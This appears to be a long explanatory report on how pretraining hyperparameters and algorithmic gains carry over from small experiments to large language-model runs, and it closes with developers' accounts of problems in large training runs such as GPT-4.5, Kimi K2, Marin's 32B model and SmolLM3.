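Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, dealt with model width and training length separately when they prepared a mixture-of-experts model for the Korean company Kakao. The final model has 155 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for each token, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. They first checked that the best learning rate stayed the same under μP as they made small models up to eight times wider. Then they trained a model a quarter as wide as the final one on about 500 billion tokens at five learning rates, and found that the best rate fell as training got longer. They extended this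 trend twentyfold in tokens, as a straight line on logarithmic axes, to get a rate of 3.85 × 10^−4 for the final run.

The run was stable and its test results were competitive, but a stable run can still have a rate that is too low. Trying other rates at 10 trillion tokens would have taken too much compute. Even on a model a tenth the size, five such runs would have used half the compute of the final run. Kim and colleagues instead tested the method on data they already had, fitting the line to the stretch from 255 to 350 billion tokens and predicting the best rates near 500 billion. The predictions were off by 4.4% on average, but 500 billion tokens is only about 1.4 times the largest token count in the fit. Extending that shorter fit to 10 trillion tokens gives a rate of about 5.1 × 10^−4, roughly a third higher than the one Kakao used, so a prediction that far out depends substantially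 on which part of the trial run is fitted.

The shorter fit gave learning rates that were slightly too high. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, found the opposite error. They trained models of 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the best rate bent upwards at larger scales, so straight lines fitted to smaller runs predicted rates that were too low. In one test, they trained the 707-million-parameter model on 5 and 8 billion tokens and extrapolated to 100 billion. A run at the predicted rate would have needed 17% more compute to match one at the best rate.

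Yang and colleagues trace the bend to the length of the weight vectors. Normalisation layers cancel out this length, so only the direction of the weights affects the model's output. The same learning rate turns a long vector less than a short one. When they extrapolated the effective learning rate, which measures how far each update turns the weights, the penalty in the same test fell from 17% to 1.2%.

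This method saves less compute than it seems to. Yang and colleagues put the trials at 13% of the final run's compute, but that counts only one run at each length. Trying all ten learning rates in their grid would take up to 130%. The trials also use the full-size model, on less data, so at the frontier they would be very large experiments. Extrapolating from smaller models instead gave a somewhat larger penalty with the effective rate, 2.2% against 1.3% at the same budget. That comparison doesn't test transfer across width with μP, because Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to model size instead.

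Researchers don't even agree on whether the best rate rises or falls with more data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, a large study from the Chinese company StepFun, fitted these formulas:

learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^(0.571)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and D the number of training tokens. Ten times the data doubles the rate. In an earlier formula from Microsoft it roughly halves the rate, much as in the formula Reflection used for Beam. Part of the disagreement is about batch size, since StepFun's batch grows with the data. But if the batch grows as StepFun recommends, Complete(d)P still lowers the rate by about 40% for ten times the data, which leaves the two rules more than a factor of three apart.

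The learning rate schedule probably explains some of the rest. Developers lower the rate towards the end of a run. Li and colleagues always finish at the same very low value, while many others finish at a tenth of the peak, which Li and colleagues show makes lower peaks look better. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), a retest of the StepFun formulas on models below 59 million parameters, argues more generally that the best rate depends on the optimizer and the schedule, so comparing rates means little unless both are held fixed. A developer who takes a formula from one paper and a schedule from another may adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

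Batch-size rules conflict in a different way. StepFun's depends only on the amount of data, one from the company DeepSeek on total compute (as C^0.327), and one from Porian and colleagues on model size (as N^0.703). If a developer makes both the model and the data ten times larger, keeping the same number of tokens per parameter, the three rules multiply the batch size by 3.7, 4.5 and 5.0, which is close enough for most purposes. If only the data grows tenfold, they multiply it by 3.7, 2.1 and 1, so the conflict matters to a developer who trains a model of the same size for much longer. Kim and colleagues avoided the question by choosing the batch size that used their chips most efficiently.

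Carrying settings over is also harder when text runs out and a model has to read the same text many times, a case Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) study in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. Under three published rules, weight decay falls with the amount of data, with data and model size together, and with width, respectively. Across 110 combinations of model size, data and repetition, Baron and colleagues found that the best weight decay fell with more unique data but rose with model size, by a factor of 2.5 for ten times the parameters. Formulas fitted to runs with at most a sixteenth of the target's compute gave nearly the best settings for a model of 398 million parameters that read 100 million tokens 32 times, while the published rules did clearly worse.

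### What it costs to find a rule

StepFun's formulas took about 3,700 training runs, 100 trillion tokens and nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips to produce. Li and colleagues put the cost at "over $1 million", which implies little more than a dollar per chip-hour. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would be about $2 million.

The numbers are roughly consistent. The dense models had between 60 million and a billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training would have taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP even if every model had a billion parameters. An H800 can do about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^24 in a million hours, so the chips probably ran at no more than about a sixth of their top speed. Such low efficiency is common with small models.

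StepFun's predicted settings came very close to the best in its main test. Li and colleagues left a model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, out of the fit and ran it with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The loss at the predicted settings was 0.09% above the best they found, equivalent to about 3% of compute on the first invented curve in the discussion of scaling laws. The error stayed within 0.25% when they changed the mix of training data and within 0.5% for mixture-of-experts models. In the main test, Kaplan's 2020 rule for the learning rate gave a loss 0.95% above the best.

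The study used hundreds of times as much compute as the test run, so it would make no sense as preparation for a single model of that size. Spread over many later runs, though, it adds little compute to each. Even a single run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours on the same chips at 40% of top speed, so the whole study would add only about 1.4% to its chip time. And since StepFun published the result, other developers can use it for free. Rules like this spread more easily than other kinds of know-how, as long as the user's optimizer and schedule match those in the study.

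### How much tuning is left

A tenfold increase in compute requires a much smaller extrapolation than these experiments tested. Under Hoffmann's rule, the model and the data each grow 3.2-fold, which makes a model of constant depth about 1.8 times wider. The GPT-3 test covered a 16-fold increase in width, and Kakao's extrapolation covered a 20-fold increase in tokens.

Small errors in the learning rate also need little extra compute to offset. In tests by Yang and colleagues, quadrupling the error in the logarithm of the rate multiplied the extra compute by about fourteen, close to the sixteen that a parabola implies. If Kakao's loss curve is about as flat as theirs, the difference between the two Kakao fits probably amounts to only a few percent of compute. A rule that moves the rate in the wrong direction could easily waste more than 10%, but a developer can find which rule suits its recipe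 by trying a few rates on small models trained for different lengths.

For a developer with a stable recipe, these methods probably remove most of the learning-rate tuning that a tenfold increase in compute would otherwise require. They remove less when the recipe changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to derive a new rule for a normalisation layer that many recent models include. They also had to correct a mistake in an earlier rule for one of Adam's minor settings. That mistake was enough to make their implementation fail the standard checks. This kind of work takes expertise more than compute, because most of it can be done on small models.

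The trials may have to get longer as the final run grows. Kim and colleagues state that their final run used 98 times the compute of the trials, but the usual estimate of compute gives that ratio for a single trial. All five trials together used about a twentieth of the final run's compute. A developer who keeps the trials at this relative size needs new ones at every step, using about 5% of the final run's compute, as on the ladder view.

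| Study | Target model | Target's compute (FLOP) | Distance from trials | Penalty against the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor Programs V*, 2022 | 6.7 billion parameters | About 10^22 | 168× in parameters | No figure |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 6 × 10^20 | No figure | 0.09% of the loss |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 420× in compute | No figure |
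| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 707 million | 4 × 10^20 | About 12× in data | 17% more compute, or 1.2% with the effective rate |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 17 billion active | 10^24 | About 100× in compute | No figure |
| Baron and colleagues, 2026 | 398 million | 8 × 10^18 | 16× in compute | Small, no figure |

The tests that measured the penalty used runs of less than 10^21 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below the largest runs of 2025. Kakao's final run was larger, but still more than two orders of magnitude below them, and its largest comparison of learning rates used only about 10^22 FLOP per run. Frontier companies have presumably tested their own rules at larger scales without publishing the results. The public experiments could easily have missed a sudden shift like the one Ghosh and colleagues produced with artificial data, if it happens only at very large scale.

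## Whether improvements found at small scale survive at large scale

Developers want better training recipes as well as good settings for the ones they have, but a change that helps a small model may help a large one more, less or not at all.

### Gains that change with compute

The compute-equivalent gain, which Reflection measured at each size on its ladder, can be written as a function of compute. If a developer spends C on the new method, the old method would need g(C) × C to reach the same loss. Suppose both methods follow a scaling law with the same floor, and the exponent is α for the old method and β for the new one. Then

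g(C) = k · C^(β/α − 1)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same everywhere, as with a method that always saves half the compute.

Small differences between the exponents add up to large effects over many tenfold increases in compute. With α = 0.050 and β = 0.055, the gain grows by 26% with each tenfold increase, so a method could have a gain of 1 (no improvement) at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of 4 at 10^26. With β = 0.045, the gain shrinks by about a fifth each time, so a method that halves the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP makes no difference at 10^23 and makes results worse beyond that. Over a single tenfold increase, a change of this size could wipe out a gain of 1.1 but would hardly matter for a gain of 3.

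### Where the gains since 2012 came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes were responsible. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

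Most components made a modest difference. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding token positions by 1.44. Normalising before each block of calculations rather than after it gave a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the standard version of Adam, gave 1.67 over plain gradient descent. The choice among common learning rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

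These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Their explanation is that an old component can do worse in a modern model than it did alongside the other parts of its time. Swapping newer parts for older ones one at a time therefore overstates what each newer part contributes. This is a good reason for developers to test a bundle of changes together, as Reflection did.

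Even with estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total came to only about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained. The team therefore looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

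The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference from 0.093 as negligible, which is fair within the range they tested. But if the difference is real, it would nearly double the gain from the modern components over the next six orders of magnitude.

The other growing gain came from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute with Hoffmann's. The team calculated this gain rather than measuring it, assuming that Hoffmann's law is correct. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

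They then extrapolated the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, and got a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better division of compute for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the first two gains, which grow with scale, make up about 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%.

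This conclusion about scale is itself extrapolated a very long way. By the usual estimate, the largest transformer in the study used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the fitted curves have to hold for nearly five more orders of magnitude of compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating so far. In models this small, the token table also holds a large share of the parameters, which distorted Kaplan's results. The smallest transformer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 32, so the table holds nearly all of its 1.6 million parameters.

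The total is therefore very uncertain. If the gap between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, and the curves meet the data at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning could also change the LSTM's curve, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. In an earlier abstract, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total for the same period at 6,930, twice the current figure. Forethought cites 21,400 from a version that extrapolated to 2025. The share due to gains that grow with scale has changed much less, from close to 90% in the earlier abstract to 88% now.

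The study also included no experiments on data. The Epoch AI essay suggests that better data may account for most of the progress, because developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. If so, the most important comparisons for developers are between datasets.

### Optimizers

Optimizers are the best-studied case of a gain that seems to shrink at larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's rule suggests. Several earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Much of that claimed speedup came from poor tuning of AdamW, since changing only the learning rate in a popular baseline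 recipe could double AdamW's speed.

The fastest optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times Hoffmann's ratio of data to parameters, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

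That trend might have led a developer to drop Muon, perhaps wrongly. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the larger models had the wrong settings, and tested this in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters, carried the learning rate to larger models with μP, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, then kept a gain of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers instead scaled Muon's settings in a way that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at the largest size fell below 1.1.

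This is a plausible explanation for the earlier result. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings to 1.2 billion parameters and checked them there with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been worse. But the studies also differ in batch size and amount of data, which may also have affected the results. Qiu and colleagues cite a third team that found a steady gain of 2 for Muon between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Published estimates of Muon's gain at roughly the same model size therefore range from 1.1 to 2, a larger difference than the decline Wen and colleagues measured.

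Later work by the same lead author supports the view that the settings were at fault. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, tested Hyperball, a method that fixes both the size of the updates and the length of the weight vectors, instead of leaving that length to weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again had a gain of about 1.1, while Muon with Hyperball had a gain of 1.2 to 1.3, and more with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so this result is weaker evidence than the smaller tests.

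*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* treats it as an open question whether Muon changes the constant or the exponent in the scaling law. The answer may depend on settings that are easy to change. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes an optimizer called ADANA, whose lead over AdamW shrinks with scale when one setting is 0.75 but grows, to a gain of about 1.4, when it is 0.85. So if a method's gain shrinks with scale in small models, it may be worth rechecking how its settings scale before abandoning it.

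### Choosing and filtering data

Comparing datasets is harder because the answer depends on what the developer measures. *DataDecide* (2025) tested the common practice of choosing data with small models. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on 25 datasets, and checked how well the small models predicted which datasets would be best for the largest ones. Predictions took much less compute for MMLU and ARC, which are both sets of exam questions, than for HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. Results on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were difficult to predict at any size. Small trials could therefore show a developer which data is best for exam questions but not which is best for other abilities. The largest models were also small by current standards. Training a billion-parameter model on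 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

The best choice about how to filter training data can reverse completely between small and large scale. Developers usually throw away most web text because it is repetitive, garbled or of little use. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often reading the same text many times.

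The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions once training was long enough. Filtered text runs out sooner, so a model has to repeat it more often. A large model also seems able to learn something from poor text without losing what it learned from good text. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model.

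The reversal took more training when the researchers used larger samples. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten over one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will outperform text filtered with a standard method, RefinedWeb, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they take as the current frontier, so developers have good reason to keep filtering for now. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both extrapolated from the same small runs by about nine orders of magnitude.

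As training gets longer, the best data filter may become less strict long before filtering stops being useful. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this for models trained on pairs of images and text. In the shortest runs, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best. As training became up to twenty times longer, the strictest filters lost their advantage because the model saw the same examples too often.

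A developer can study this effect in a small run by shrinking the supply of text along with the model. Mohri and colleagues saw the reversal at small scale because they did this. If the small model has unlimited fresh text, a strict filter will look good because no text has to repeat. Training with ten times the compute on the same archive changes the ratio of compute to data, so a developer who does this can't rely on an old test of the filter, even if it was accurate.

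### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

In their total, Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Forethought thinks this is too low and cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. These studies suggest that small trials undervalue the design, but they disagree on the size of the gain. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain with a hundredth of that compute.

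Forethought also suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depend on scale, though nobody has measured the gain as a function of compute. A small model that never solves a problem has no successes to reward, so experiments below a certain size may reveal nothing. A developer may be able to lower this minimum size by choosing easier problems.

### Does a growing gain need a large trial?

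If the best ideas work better with more compute, finding them may take a lot of compute. Josephson (2025) argues this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI about a preprint by Sanderson, Josephson and colleagues. They divided past advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only, or mainly, with a lot of compute. In experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three advances of the first kind together gave a gain of about 3.5. They estimated the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances of the second kind account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, and concludes that developing and validating them required large amounts of compute.

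The evidence shows that some gains grow with scale, but not that small experiments would have missed them. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM after only about 10^15 FLOP of training, which takes a modern chip a few seconds. The papers that introduced the transformer, modern mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention used runs of very roughly 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest runs today. Larger experiments certainly helped refine these ideas, but the ideas had shown promise long before anyone trained a model at today's scale.

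Multi-query attention was the only advance of the second kind that the preprint's experiments tested. It did not reduce the training loss, but it is meant to save memory when a finished model writes text. All the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) share one set of stored values, so with 64 heads the store shrinks to a sixty-fourth of its size. Researchers can calculate this saving on paper for a model of any size.

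Some gains barely show in a direct comparison at small scale but can still be predicted from small runs. At 10^20 FLOP, for example, Hoffmann's rule beats Kaplan's by only about 20%, and a developer who compared the two there might not have bothered to switch. But Porian and colleagues showed that careful small runs are enough to find the right rule, from which one can calculate that the gain will become very large as compute grows.

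But history may make small experiments look more reliable than they are. An idea that did badly in small tests but would have worked with a hundred times the compute probably never became famous. The largest advances are also the easiest to notice early, and frontier companies may now depend on subtler ones that they keep secret.

Josephson also answers an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued that developers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson thinks they probably do, but that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of top speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, which is far more than most academic studies use but only about 1/4,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. If experiments of that size are enough to identify the best ideas, developers need intermediate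 trials, as on the ladder view, but not near-frontier ones.

### How close to the final run a test must be

| Change | Range tested | How the gain changed |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | About 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP | Grew from 7.9 to 29 |
| AdamW to Muon (Wen and colleagues) | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters | Shrank to about 1.1 |
| AdamW to Muon, with settings scaled differently (Qiu and colleagues) | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Stayed near 1.4 |
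| Filtered to unfiltered text (Mohri and colleagues) | 15 million to 1 billion parameters | Changed from a loss to a gain |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts (Forethought, citing two studies) | Up to at least 10^22 FLOP | Grew, by disputed amounts |

Most improvements bring much smaller gains than the transformer did. Josephson cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that frontier companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. Small gains are hard to extrapolate because, as with forecasts of the loss, a tiny error in the loss means a much larger error in compute.

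Suppose a developer measures a method's gain at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, and random differences between runs make each measurement uncertain by 4%. Extending the straight line between the two points gives an uncertainty of about 6% at 10^23 FLOP and about 14% at 10^26. A twofold gain would survive either forecast. A 10% gain would probably survive the forecast to 10^23 but could easily disappear in the forecast to 10^26.

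A developer can reduce this kind of error without larger trials. Repeating each measurement sixteen times would cut it to a quarter, and testing both the old and the new method each time would still take only about 0.3% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. But repetition can't show whether the line stays straight at larger scales. Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate departs from its small-scale trend, and an optimizer's gain can also depart from its trend if developers scale the settings by the wrong rule. Only a larger run can reveal a change in trend that begins beyond the scale of the trials, though such a change is less likely within a tenfold increase than within a jump of several orders of magnitude.

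Large gains with a known cause therefore need the least retesting. A developer who adopted the transformer years ago has benefited more from it with every increase in compute, without having to discover it again. Savings that follow from arithmetic, such as those of multi-query attention, also carry over to larger scales. A new optimizer is worth retesting near the target scale, especially if its lead is only 10 or 20%. So is a combination of changes that the developer has only tested separately. A data filter needs a new test whenever compute grows faster than the supply of text, but that test can use a small model if the developer shrinks the supply to match.

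## What developers report from large training runs

A controlled experiment varies one or two choices on hardware and software that already work. A final training run combines all the new choices with new chips and new code, so it can go wrong in ways the experiments do not cover. OpenAI has publicly discussed one such run, a roughly tenfold step beyond GPT-4, and three organisations with smaller training budgets have published what went wrong in theirs.

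### OpenAI's step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. Whole-numbered GPT generations were about a hundredfold apart in compute, so the half generation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is about a tenfold step. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) attributes the model's abilities to more compute, more data, and new ideas in architecture and optimization. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the training run on video with three people who had worked on it.

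The GPT-4.5 project took about two years, according to the discussion notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. OpenAI may have spent some of that time waiting for chips, because it started planning when it knew that a large new cluster was coming. Work to reduce the risks began about a year before the final run and included several very large trial runs. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Behind GPT-4.5* that the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, added new features one by one, and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. The team also ran a large trial six to nine months before the final run to check that the model's design suited the computer systems.

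This is an example of the ladder view applied to a tenfold increase at the frontier. But OpenAI did not say how large the trials were, so their cost is unknown.

Even after the trials, OpenAI began the final run with many known problems unsolved, as it almost always does. Training was so slow early on that it was projected to take about two years to finish. The estimate fell as engineers fixed faults, and some changes they made midway helped more than they had expected. According to Hamamoto, the loss continued to follow the scaling laws, but the team had not foreseen how differently the parts of the recipe would scale, or some of the model's abilities.

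OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Big Technology that the company often stops a large run, works out what is happening and restarts it. He said it had also done this with GPT-4 and its reasoning models, and described all of these runs as experiments. OpenAI therefore learns some of what it needs to know about a new scale during the final run.

OpenAI also had to change its software because no single cluster had enough chips. The team spread the run over several clusters and changed how the system manages the model's weights and the other values needed to continue training. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that the old system could not have handled the run and that even the new one was near its limit. For another tenfold step, he most wanted a system that keeps working when parts of it fail. Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency, said that in some areas OpenAI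 was now short of data rather than compute, and would need algorithms that learn more from the same text. Using more chips with the existing methods would not meet either need.

In the same discussion, the team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Similarly, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, says that two or three people could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 today.

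Know-how makes it much easier to repeat work at an old scale. But both estimates count people rather than compute, and OpenAI's five to ten people would have the company's code and records to work with. The GPT-4.5 team had the same know-how and still needed two years and hundreds of colleagues. It is hard to say how much of that work came from the larger scale, because OpenAI was also trying to improve the recipe. A plain copy of GPT-4 with ten times the compute might have taken far fewer people.

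### Why Google kept doing big runs

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that researchers have long lists of ideas and test each at several scales to see whether its benefit follows a trend. Some trends hold very well, Douglas said, but others break, and a change that helps small models can hurt large ones, so the team has to guess which trends to trust. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that for every smooth curve in a published report there must be many runs that plateaued, and Douglas agreed.

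As a rule of thumb, Hugging Face's researchers confidently drop a change if it hurts a small model. If it helps, they test it for longer before they trust it. Hassabis has said that some of the most valuable ideas fail at toy scale, so he would presumably object to dropping a change because it hurts a small model.

Douglas also explained why a company should keep doing big runs when it could spend the compute on more research. A team that works only at moderate scale may collect many improvements that work there and drift away from recipes that would work at a larger scale. Regular runs near the frontier expose this problem before the team has built too much on the wrong methods. They also reveal abilities that smaller models lack.

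This is a good reason to train large models regularly, but a weaker reason to pay for separate large trials as well. A company that releases a model at each new scale gets much of this information from the final run. When it next increases compute tenfold, it already has a full-length run at a tenth of the new scale. If that model sold well, the sales covered the cost of the run. The company still lacks evidence about whatever it has changed since then.

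Douglas thought the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. If that relationship held at every size, doubling the compute would speed up the work by about 60%. This was an off-the-cuff guess, and Douglas had mostly worked on running finished models efficiently, with some work on pretraining. The testimony is also not independent of Hassabis's, since the two worked at the same company and Douglas referred to Hassabis's interview. Like Hassabis, Douglas named no method that had failed at scale.

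### When learning itself goes wrong

Some problems arise even when the chips and code work as intended. For example, the numbers inside the model can grow too large, or the updates can stop improving it. These learning problems are the most directly relevant to whether a training recipe still works at a larger scale.

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For training, Moonshot used Muon, the newer optimizer whose advantage at large scale researchers were still debating.

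The difficulty was in the attention mechanism. Each attention head scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one by multiplying a list of numbers called a query by another called a key. An exponential function then turns the scores into weights. A token that scores 5 points more than another gets about 150 times as much weight, and one that scores 100 points more gets practically all the weight. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the scores can keep growing under Muon and make training unstable.

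*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes the clip that Moonshot used as a remedy. The training software records the largest score in each head, and if it exceeds 100, scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys. If a head's largest score reaches 400, for example, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100.

Moonshot reports that the problem appeared in a mid-sized trial, where the scores soon passed 1,000, and that the final run had no loss spikes with the clip in place. A trial well below the final size therefore revealed the problem in time for Moonshot to solve it.

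*MUON-RT* used Muon to train an existing 7-billion-parameter model a little further. The model's largest score was already about 4,800, but it changed by no more than 1%, and the clip turned out to be unnecessary. So large scores do not always make training fail, and a developer who tried Muon only on a finished model could have missed the problem and concluded that Muon was safe.

Now that researchers know about the problem, they can study it deliberately. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* examines runs in which attention collapses because the chips calculate with low precision. Scaling down the query and key weights at the first alarm rescued both test runs, while an adjustment at the same point that changed only how attention scores become attention weights rescued neither.

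Marin's 32-billion-parameter training run, which used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, is an example of a scaling ladder failing. Marin reused the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model, and the run became unstable. Marin had rescaled the learning rate for the larger model but still saw many more loss spikes than before. At first the model recovered quickly from each spike, and people outside the project disagreed about whether to worry.

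The team tried gentler measures first. At step 56,400 it tightened the limit on the gradients (the raw corrections that the optimizer turns into updates). At about step 72,200 it also limited the updates themselves, but soon afterwards it accidentally switched this limit off for a few thousand steps. It also set the software to skip unusually large updates. These measures may have made the spikes milder, but by step 80,000 the spikes were unavoidable.

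Marin then rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. Switching to the Muon optimizer also helped only briefly. The team then added QK-Norm, which normalises the queries and keys so that the attention scores cannot grow without limit, to the partly trained model and continued from step 80,000. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the total, and the spikes disappeared.

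Size alone does not explain Marin's spikes, because its 8-billion-parameter model and an earlier trial with 70 billion parameters were both stable without QK-Norm. Meta also seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. Marin suspects that better hyperparameters might have been enough to prevent the spikes. Its peak learning rate was 7 × 10^−4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.2 × 10^−4 for a 67-billion-parameter model, according to a comparison by Hugging Face. Marin's batches were larger, which allows a higher rate, but probably not one twice as high. Hyperparameter transfer might have prevented the problem, but nobody has retrained the model to check.

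Marin could also have avoided the spikes without running any trial, because researchers at Google DeepMind and the OLMo project had already reported that QK-Norm protects large models against them. Marin considered using QK-Norm from the start but decided against it, partly out of what the team calls "hubris" after its 8-billion-parameter run went smoothly.

Some reports from 2026 describe smoother runs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the American company Arcee AI trained a 400-billion-parameter model with Muon on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Arcee's team cites Moonshot's report, so it knew what could go wrong. Marin's 2026 mixture-of-experts run, the one Liang reported, went better than forecast. Neither run exceeded the scale that frontier companies had already reached, but both suggest that solutions spread quickly once published.

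### Faults in software and data

In 2025, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a comparatively small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The company had a working recipe from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 but decided to test everything again. It still had to throw away the first trillion tokens of training.

The loss looked normal throughout. The team noticed the fault because it had kept test scores from partly trained versions of SmolLM2, a smaller model, and the larger model was doing no better at the same stage. The fault was in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer's weights across several chips. Each chip should fill its share with different random numbers before training starts. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that all the chips used the same random seed, the number that determines the random sequence,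 so their shares started out identical.

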